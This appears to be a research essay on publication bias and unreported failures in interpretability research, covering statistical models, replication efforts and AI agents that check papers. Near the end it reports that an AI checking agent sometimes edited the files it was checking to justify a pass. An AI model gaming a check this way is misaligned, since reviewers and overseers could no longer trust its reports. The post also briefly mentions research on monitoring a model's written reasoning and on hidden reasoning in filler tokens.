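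Now suppose that weak baselines make 30% of the true failures look like successes. That is 240 tasks, and researchers publish 192 of them as successes. They publish only 56 of the remaining 560 failures. Readers now see 408 results, of which 352 (86%) report success. Only 160 of those 352 (45%) are real successes.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any interpretability tool, but the ratio a/b = 8 has a precedent in medicine. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive but only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative, a ratio of about 8 between the two rates. They published another five negative trials as if they were positive, which has the same effect on readers as a weak baseline.

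But the ratio varies, even for the same kind of drug. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a different study of antidepressant trials, which found that researchers had published 98% of positive trials and 48% of negative ones, a ratio of about 2.

### Reasoning back from the published share

Readers have the opposite problem, because they know the published share s and want to know p. Rearranging the formula gives

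p / (1 − p) = (b/a) × s / (1 − s).

In the first example, two published successes for every failure give s/(1 − s) = 2. Dividing by 8 gives 0.25, or one true success for every four failures, so p is 20%.

The size of the distortion depends heavily on the ratio a/b. The table shows what a reader should conclude if 90% of the published results on a tool are successes and there are no weak baselines.

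| a/b | Where researchers have found a similar ratio | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no publication bias | 90% |
| 2 | antidepressant trials, higher count of published failures | 82% |
| 3 | TESS survey experiments | 75% |
| 8 | antidepressant trials, lower count of published failures | 53% |
| 26 | political science, main estimate | 26% |
| 100 | political science, upper end | 8% |

The same published record could therefore come from an excellent tool or a nearly useless one. Weak baselines add another unknown, the share w of true failures that they make look like successes. The formula then gives only the apparent success rate q, and the true rate is p = (q − w)/(1 − w). In the second example, a reader who allowed for publication bias but not for weak baselines would conclude that the tool works on 44% of tasks, when it works on only 20%.

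Rosenthal, who popularised the image of the file drawer, proposed calculating how many unpublished null studies it would take to cancel out the published evidence. Scargle shows that even an implausibly large number can be falsely reassuring, because the calculation assumes that the unpublished studies average out to no effect. If there is no effect and researchers publish only the luckiest positive results, the remaining studies must average slightly below zero, so fewer of them are needed to cancel out the published evidence.

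In Scargle's example, 1,000 teams study an effect that doesn't exist, and only the 50 that get the strongest results by chance publish. Taken together, the 50 studies look overwhelmingly convincing. By Rosenthal's method, the estimate is that it would take about 78 unpublished studies for every published one to explain them away, but in this example 19 are enough.

### How false claims become accepted

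Nissen and colleagues modelled how a scientific community's beliefs change as papers appear, whereas the worked example only counts papers. In their model, researchers test one claim repeatedly until the community either accepts it as fact or rejects it. A test of a false claim comes out positive with probability α, and a test of a true claim comes out negative with probability β. Readers know both error rates and update their beliefs correctly, except that they assume researchers publish every result.

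Each published positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − β)/α, and each negative one multiplies them by β/(1 − α). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, these factors are 16 and about 0.21. Suppose researchers test a false claim 100 times and get five positive results and 95 negative ones. They publish all the positive results but only five of the negative ones. Readers who started at even odds see five results on each side, but each positive result shifts the odds more than a negative one does, so they conclude that the odds are more than 400 to 1 in favour of the claim.

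If researchers publish too few negative results, each new paper on a false claim will on average make readers more confident in it. With these error rates, this happens when a negative result is less than about 9% as likely to be published as a positive one. Readers can still accept some false claims by chance when that figure is higher. Nissen and colleagues found that many false claims were accepted when it was below 20% or 30%, depending on how much evidence the community demanded. True claims were almost always accepted.

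Demanding more evidence didn't reliably help. When the average paper points the wrong way, waiting for more papers only makes the mistake more certain.

Nissen and colleagues also considered what happens when false positives are more common than readers think, as they are when baselines are weak. If readers believe that 5% of tests of a false claim come out positive but the real figure is 25%, the 9% threshold rises to about 59%. Some false claims could then become accepted even if researchers published every negative result.

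This model describes claims that are either true or false, so it doesn't cover "SAEs are useful", which can be true for one task and false for another. A narrower claim fits better, such as that sparse probes handle unfamiliar data better than linear probes do. Even then, Nissen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may lose interest before the question is settled, leaving a false claim neither accepted nor rejected.

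### Why reported accuracy can fall as studies grow

In published work on diagnosing brain disorders with machine learning, larger studies tend to report lower accuracy, even though a classifier trained on more data should do at least as well as one trained on less. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) presents a model to explain this pattern and correct for it.

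They describe the accuracy a team measures with n samples as

y = A + αnᵝ + noise.

A is the best accuracy that any amount of data would allow. α and β, which are unrelated to the error rates above, are both negative, so the middle term lowers accuracy when there is little data. The noise includes luck and overfitting, such as when a team keeps adjusting its classifier to the same test data. Both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. A team publishes only if y is above a threshold, which is lower for larger studies.

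As a made-up example, suppose the true accuracy is 75% and small studies typically miss it by about 5 percentage points in either direction. If only teams that measure more than 80% publish, about one team in six will publish, and the published average will be nearly 83%. Scores vary much less in large studies, so the published average is closer to the truth.

Saidi and colleagues fitted their model to published accuracies and compared the estimated limits with later, larger studies.

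| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a large study | Samples in that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The first two large studies fall within the estimated range, but the third is well below it. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the classifier in the autism study could be improved. The correction may also have been too small, and three comparisons are too few to show which explanation is right.

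They also had to estimate the publication threshold from the lowest accuracies that teams published. Scargle considered such selection rules unknowable because psychological and social factors shape every step of publication. The method can work well if teams follow a threshold, as they did in the simulations by Saidi and colleagues, but it may not if teams publish for other reasons, such as the fame of the tool.

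Interpretability researchers could still look for the same warning sign by collecting published comparisons and checking whether tools beat their baselines by less in studies with more datasets. This would need many comparable studies, which the field may not have yet. Smaller gains in larger studies wouldn't prove publication bias, since those studies may also use better baselines.

### What two negative results can show

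In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues could name two negative results on downstream tasks. One was the attempt to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. In the other, Chaudhary and Geiger found that SAE latents were worse than a model's own neurons at separating kinds of geographic information. Kantamneni and colleagues also listed three studies in which SAEs had helped with downstream tasks, but noted that each concerned a single example and that the baselines varied in quality.

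These five studies could have come from very different success rates. If researchers ran only five tests and published them all, SAEs succeeded in 60% of them. If researchers instead published successes and failures at the rates in the worked example, the three published successes would imply about four successes in total, and the two published failures would imply 20 failures. Researchers would then have run about 24 tests, and SAEs would have succeeded in about 16% of them.

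Nothing in the five papers shows which of these histories is right, and both may be partly true. The first would be consistent with researchers' reliance on proxy metrics, and the second with how easy it is to drop a failed test. Even without publication bias, five tests are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

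The list is also not a random sample. Kantamneni and colleagues named the studies they knew of, and they cite two more positive results on probing elsewhere in the paper. Adding those would raise the share of published results that are positive from 60% to 71%.

More negative results appeared later in 2025. They could reflect more testing, if researchers had rarely tried SAEs on practical tasks before, or the first prominent reports may have encouraged teams to publish failures they had been holding back. Asking each team when it ran its experiments would help distinguish these explanations.

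### Where the missing counts could come from

To calculate a failure rate for interpretability, someone would need a list of started projects like the one TESS keeps. There are at least three places to start compiling one:

- **Fellowship cohorts.** Programmes such as MATS know who took part and usually what they planned to study. Two of the studies described earlier, on directions for pleasantness and on SAE probing, began there. But fellows are mostly newcomers, so their projects may fail more often than others, and a fellow may try and drop several ideas before settling on a project.
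- **Grant lists.** Funders know which projects they paid for, and an application describes the plan before there are results. Small experiments that nobody needed a grant for would be missing.
- **Rejected submissions.** Conferences keep records of the papers they turn down, and there are a lot of them. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, gives figures for ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, which received about 7,000 submissions in 2024 and nearly 20,000 in 2026. Only some of these concern interpretability.

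Rejected submissions would be the easiest to study, but studying only those could miss most of the failures, because conferences have no record of results that were never written up. The TESS researchers never wrote up most of their unpublished null results.

Fellowship cohorts seem the most promising group to survey, since they include people who gave up early. A survey of 100 projects that each made one clear comparison could estimate a success rate of around 20% to within about 8 percentage points. Getting everyone to answer would be harder, because people with failed projects may be less willing to reply. The surveyors would also have to recheck the baselines, or they would count some failures as successes.

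### When failures become easier to publish

Publication bias can also change over time. Nissen and colleagues describe a case from evolutionary biology, where researchers proposed that animals with more symmetrical bodies are more successful at finding mates. The first papers all reported strong links, but over time a growing share found none. This is probably because journals had little interest in null results until many people believed the idea, which made those results surprising.

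When Nissen and colleagues changed their model so that negative results became easier to publish as belief in a claim grew, far fewer false claims became accepted. The attention given to Google DeepMind's report on SAEs may be an example of this effect in interpretability, since so many researchers had been using the tool.

The bias could also reverse once a method has fallen out of favour. Researchers who expect it to fail may stop looking for bugs when it scores badly, and reviewers may doubt a success. Suppose again that a tool succeeds on 20% of tasks. When researchers were eight times as likely to publish a success as a failure, 67% of the published results were successes. If they now publish half of the failures but only a fifth of the successes, that share drops to 9%. The tool would appear to have become much worse, even though its actual success rate had not changed.

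The picture of SAEs shows some signs of distortion. In AxBench, poor descriptions of the latents partly caused the low steering scores, and Hendrycks and Hiscott listed SAEs as a disappointment without mentioning any successes. But researchers are still publishing positive results on SAEs, including the October 2026 work on matching theorems, so failures haven't displaced successes in the literature.

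The bias may also differ between tools at any one time, which makes it risky to compare them by their published records. Suppose a new tool works on 20% of tasks, and its inventors are eight times as likely to publish a success as a failure. An established tool works on 40%, and researchers are equally likely to publish either result. Readers would see a success rate of 67% for the new tool and 40% for the established one, and would choose the worse tool. SAEs now have many published failures partly because many people have tested them. A newer tool may have none because only its inventors have tested it.

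## What would get more failures reported?

In the TESS survey experiments, most of the unpublished null results had never been written up. Journals more open to null results could have changed that only if researchers had known about the new policy and believed in it. In interpretability, failures also get lost in comment threads or look like successes because of a weak baseline, and each of these three problems needs a different remedy.

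| How failures get lost | Proposed remedy | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody writes them up | Informal notes, or short summaries that funders require | A few good examples, but open platforms in biomedicine still have too few null results |
| Venues reject them, or authors expect them to | Review before the results are known | Far more negative results in psychology, but no known trial in interpretability |
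| Few people can find them | A shared platform for critiques and small results | None yet |
| They look like successes | Neutral comparisons, replications and automatic checks of code | These find many errors, but their effect on what researchers publish is unknown |

None of these helps scientists whose employer won't let them publish, although outsiders can still test any tool the company has released.

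### Making failures quicker to write up

Informal progress notes like Google DeepMind's take less work than a paper and have made some failures public. But an easy outlet isn't enough. Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025) report in *Ending publication bias* that null findings are still underrepresented on preprint servers and data repositories, where publishing is easier than in journals. One of these servers, bioRxiv, even has a section for contradictory results.

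Curry and colleagues point out that researchers may have good reasons for stopping early. Researchers often lose confidence in an idea before they have checked its failure as carefully as they would check a success. To write up the failure properly, they would have to run more experiments on an idea they no longer believe in.

One suggestion is that funders ask each project for a one-page report of null results, which could also list planned work that never started. Reviewers could read it when the researcher next applies for money. The report would cover abandoned projects that are never submitted to a journal. If fellowship programmes such as MATS asked every fellow for the same page, interpretability would begin to have a list of started projects, which it now lacks. Nobody has shown that this works, and researchers might fill the page with vague statements, but even a bare list would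 make the projects easier to count.

### Have language models made failures worth publishing?

Lee argues that leaving failures in the file drawer made sense when finding someone else's failure took more effort than repeating it. But a language model can now read more than a hundred thousand words in seconds. A student could ask one whether anybody has already tried a particular kind of probe, and avoid spending months on one that is known to fail.

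Lee also thinks failures should be published so that language models can learn from them. Models trained on a literature full of successes may overestimate the chance that a new experiment will work. They may also make poor reviewers, which matters because a detection company flagged 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated.

These claims are untested, but Lee proposes a way to test them. Researchers would give language models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, hide the outcomes, and ask how likely each trial was to succeed. They would then repeat the test after showing the models related successes, related failures, both, or both with an analysis of what caused the failures. Lee expects that seeing only successes would make the predictions worse. The models may have read about the outcomes during training, but using trials that finished after training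 would avoid this problem.

The argument about search is the most convincing, but AI agents make it quicker to repeat a probing experiment as well as to look one up. Repeating a failed experiment may therefore still be easier than finding a report of it and deciding whether to trust it.

Better search also can't find failures that nobody wrote down. Suppose a failed project took 100 hours and writing it up would take another 20. The write-up saves time overall if it has more than a one-in-five chance of sparing one other person the same project. But the author would be spending those 20 hours to save someone else's time. Lee doesn't offer a solution to this and admits that "a failure publication system that no one uses solves nothing".

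Lee supports the claim that models can learn from failures by citing a study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions. Lee distinguishes between failures of method, sound experiments that found nothing, and ambiguous cases where nobody can tell which of these happened. A chemist can usually tell that a reaction has failed, but many interpretability failures would be ambiguous, and it isn't clear how much a model or a person could learn from those.

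### Accepting papers before the results exist

Results-blind review is meant to assure authors that they can publish negative results. Gencoglu and colleagues proposed it for machine learning in 2019. Authors submit a hypothesis and a plan for the experiments, and reviewers suggest improvements. The venue accepts the paper before the authors run the experiments, then publishes it whatever the results.

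Registered Reports in psychology, which journals accept before the results are known, provide the best evidence for any of these remedies. Positive results appear in 44% of them, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format partly for hypotheses they doubt, but it would still help get failures reported, because those hypotheses are the most likely to fail.

Some interpretability experiments would fit this format well. Google DeepMind's team could have submitted its prediction that sparse probes would do better than linear ones on unfamiliar data, together with the model, datasets and baselines. Reviewers might then have raised Marks's objection that even a perfect SAE could do worse than a linear probe on such a test, while the team could still change the test.

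Registered Reports suit exploratory work less well, since researchers looking for unknown concepts can't say in advance which ones they will find. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that the format doesn't suit every study, though some researchers are trying to extend it to exploratory work.

Interpretability experiments take little time or money, which also makes cheating easier. A student can train a probe in an afternoon and submit the plan only if the probe works, while a psychologist whose study needs hundreds of participants couldn't easily do the same. Reviewers could make such cheating harder by choosing some of the datasets themselves, or by asking for a test on a model that hasn't come out yet.

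Reviewers' time is another obstacle. Gencoglu and colleagues concede that machine learning has too few good reviewers to handle every paper this way. Venues could reserve the format for tests of widely used tools, where a wrong answer would mislead the most people.

Venues could also say that they want negative results. Curry and colleagues cite an analysis of 215 neuroscience journals, of which 180 did not explicitly welcome null studies. Only 14 seemed to accept them without extra conditions, such as stronger evidence than a positive result would need. Adding a sentence to a call for papers would take little effort and might persuade authors who wrongly expect a rejection to submit.

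If reviewers are biased, the sentence won't be enough. Earlier studies of medical journals mostly pointed to little or no editorial bias, but Curry and colleagues cite others in which null results received harsher reviews. They want publishers to track how many positive and negative papers they receive and accept. Doing this at machine learning conferences would help show whether authors are right to expect rejection for negative results.

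Some venues ask for failures directly. Computer vision researchers held a workshop on negative results in 2017. Similar workshops began in 2020 for language processing (Insights from Negative Results in NLP) and for machine learning in general (I Can't Believe It's Not Better). The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, and doesn't require the method to be new or better than existing methods. These outlets give students a publication to list on a CV, but it is hard to know how many of the papers would otherwise have stayed unpublished.

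### Comparisons by people with nothing to sell

A special venue for failures has the disadvantage of separating them from the successes they should be read alongside. Boulesteix and Eugster would rather publish failures within large, neutral comparison studies. They set three conditions for such a study:

- Its main purpose is the comparison, not the introduction of a new method.
- Its authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months ago is less neutral than someone who has used several of them in practice.
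- The authors choose the methods, datasets and scores in a rational way, for example by including every method that meets a stated rule and sampling datasets from the whole area of interest.

AxBench, which compared ways of steering a model, doesn't meet the first condition because the same paper introduced one of the methods. The probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues comes much closer. It also used 113 datasets. Boulesteix and Eugster found that comparisons often include no more than 10 to 15, which they thought was probably too few. If two methods are equally good, there is still about a 12% chance that either one will win on at least 11 of 15 datasets. With 113 independent datasets, luck would almost never give one method the same share of wins.

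Neutral researchers may know less about a method than its inventors. AxBench, for example, relied on descriptions of latents that were often wrong. To get round this, the inventors could tune their method first, and a neutral team could then run the final test on data the inventors haven't seen.

Boulesteix and Eugster think comparison studies would spread negative findings without filling journals with papers about single failures. Readers tend to cite comparison studies often, and an author whose idea has failed could still make use of the work. But somebody has to organise the study, and it can't include a method whose inventor abandoned it without telling anyone.

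A shared benchmark lets researchers keep adding new methods to the same comparison. It will include the methods that score badly only if the organisers run every method themselves or require everyone to submit scores, since inventors can otherwise keep bad scores private. The tests also have to be reliable, and several standard SAE tests weren't.

### A platform for results that fit no paper

Lan and colleagues want to make it easier to find failures that researchers have already mentioned somewhere. They propose a platform where anyone could post a replication, a critique, a negative result or a half-finished experiment, along with the code. Others could comment on it at any time or continue the work. They call this continuous reviewing, and it would add to peer review rather than replace it.

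The platform would record who contributed what, so that a student could show an employer a failed replication or a careful review. This addresses the incentive problem that Lee leaves open, but only if employers come to value such contributions.

The discussions would also produce guidelines. Someone might propose that every study of a circuit should include a certain test, and link to the experiments that show why. If another researcher found a flaw in those experiments, it would be discussed on the same page as the proposal, and the community could change the guideline. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to cover only minimum requirements. This has a precedent in biology, where researchers agreed in 2001 on the minimum information that studies of gene activity should report.

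The most unusual part of the proposal is a system for tracking which claims depend on which others. Suppose ten papers each made a claim that assumed causal tracing finds the best place to edit a fact. When Hase and colleagues showed that it doesn't, the system would have marked all ten claims as doubtful and alerted the people following them. At present, readers have to notice the connection themselves. AI agents would help trace these links, and people would check their work.

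Lan and colleagues also suggest calculating how likely each claim is to be true, using rules that combine the evidence for and against it. The resulting probability could look more exact than the judgments behind it. If the system contains only published successes, it will also produce confident estimates from a biased record. The warnings about broken assumptions seem more useful, because they don't need a precise probability.

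Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no users yet. They point to LessWrong as evidence that researchers will discuss each other's work without formal rewards. But it is unclear why people would leave LessWrong for a new site with fewer readers. Adding tags and links between claims to a forum that researchers already use might provide much of the same benefit.

### Paying people to check

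Some failures are hidden in papers that report success, and someone has to repeat the work to find them. *zroe1's Shortform* reported that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate. It described one popular paper as "mostly false", with good statistics that depended on a very specific way of running the evaluation. zroe1 estimated that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year.

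When a reader asked for the paper's name, the author declined, partly because they might be wrong. The failure therefore stayed unreported even after the author had complained about it in public. One reason for caution, another commenter explained, is that some papers are basically right but depend on unwritten details, and a replicator can easily mistake these papers for misleading ones.

Readers offered money for replications. One expected to donate at least $100,000 to a good replication organisation. Another offered $250 for a good-faith replication and a further $250 if the paper turned out to be wrong. The second offer would reverse the usual incentive, since a replicator would earn twice as much for finding that the paper was wrong.

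By early 2026, the same researcher was recruiting for a replication fellowship called Second Look, according to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*. In *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, an account of its first summer, the group behind the fellowship, Second Look Research, reports that Google's results on chain-of-thought monitorability (whether people can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning) still hold for newer models such as GPT-5.5. The group also wants to keep tracking an experiment on whether models can use meaningless extra tokens for hidden reasoning, but neither this nor the Google work tests an interpretability tool.

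The fellows ran into incomplete code and settings that differed from those in the papers. Once they had a working version, they could add a new model with a single command. Rerunning a paper on a new model costs up to about $5,000, and writing up the result can take longer than the engineering. The group plans to post a notice even when a rerun finds nothing unexpected, so its null results should become public by default.

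Second Look chooses papers it considers important, so its results can't show what share of all papers would fail. To avoid this problem, Transparent Replications, a psychology project, picks recent papers at random from top journals. Replicating a random sample of interpretability papers would also be useful, though it would still miss work that was never written up as a paper.

### Can an AI agent do the checking?

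Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. It works in three stages:

1. It compares the plan, the code and the conclusions to see whether they agree.
2. It runs the code and then repeats the experiment without seeing the original report. A separate agent compares the two sets of results.
3. It tests whether the findings also hold for a new model, new data or a related task.

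They tried it on 30 projects, 20 of them produced by AI agents, and more than 90% failed at least one item on a reproducibility checklist. Some items covered minor faults such as repeated blocks of code. The checking agent also ran three times on each project, and an item counted as failed if it failed in any run. The result therefore doesn't mean that 90% of published interpretability research is wrong.

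Some of the problems were serious, however. One AI-written report claimed strong support for a circuit even though the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. Another project's report gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it came from only the first 20 examples. The agent got 0.72 with all the data. One project by human researchers lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

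The agent found 67 of the 87 problems human evaluators found, as well as 51 they missed. Its agreement with the humans fell from above 80% to about 45% on average when it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. The evaluators were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each project, so the agreement might be lower with outsiders.

Getting the same result by rerunning a paper's code doesn't show that the result is right. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. It found that over 85% of the results were fully computationally reproducible, but that about a quarter of the studies had coding errors.

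In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. Checklists are also more useful for finding specific faults than for certifying a paper. Bai and colleagues found that yes-or-no checklists handle mixed evidence badly, and they stress that passing does not guarantee quality. Lan and colleagues likewise warn against treating a completed checklist of their guidelines as proof that a study is sound.

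Automatic checks could save reviewers time and let them concentrate on whether the question was worth asking and whether the conclusion follows. The human evaluators took 2.2 hours per project on average. They often needed more than three hours for projects by human researchers, which the agent checked in about one hour.

Research by AI agents leaves a record of prompts, plans and experiments, including the ones that failed. If laboratories kept and shared these records, outsiders could count failed attempts that a human researcher would have forgotten.

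### What a negative report needs

Publishing more failures would do little good if readers couldn't learn from them. Lee thinks a large number of careless reports could be worse than the current lack of reports. Boulesteix and Eugster admit that they, like most researchers, have more disappointing ideas than good ones, and that nobody would want to read about all the disappointing ones. A negative report deserves more attention if it rules out the obvious alternative explanations for the failure.

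Researchers who report a failure should put as much effort into making the tool work as its inventors would, and list what they tried. Google DeepMind's team retrained its SAEs on chat data after the first poor results, which made it harder to attribute the failure to the wrong training data.

The report should compare the tool with a strong baseline and give both scores. If the tool ties with a weak baseline, readers learn little about either.

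**A positive control** is a case where researchers already know that the method or the test should succeed. Before reporting that sparse probes can't detect harmful requests, a student could run the same code on the phrase "living room", which a single latent detected almost perfectly in English. If the probe fails there too, the code probably has a bug. A different tool's success can also show that the test works. In *Pando*, SAE scores couldn't identify which information a model used, but gradient scores could, so it was possible to find the answer.

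A positive control can make a failed test more informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tool has a 50% chance of being good, and that in a test without bugs, a good tool passes 80% of the time and a bad one never does. If there is a 30% chance of a bug that makes any tool fail, a failed test lowers the chance that the tool is good from 50% to 31%. If a successful control reduces the chance of such a bug to 3%, the same failed test lowers the chance that the tool is good to 18%.

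Researchers who report a failure should name the models, layers, tasks and tool versions they tested, and state the smallest improvement they could have detected. Others can then build on a specific claim, such as "These SAEs did not improve harmful-request detection at layer 20 of this model." If a paper says only that "SAEs don't work", readers may repeat a conclusion that the experiment didn't support.

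Meeting all four requirements could take a student weeks, which would discourage the people who already leave their failures unpublished. They could instead post a short note on what they tried, what happened and which explanations they haven't ruled out. Such a note is weak evidence against the tool, but it gives the next student a place to start and allows someone to count the attempt.
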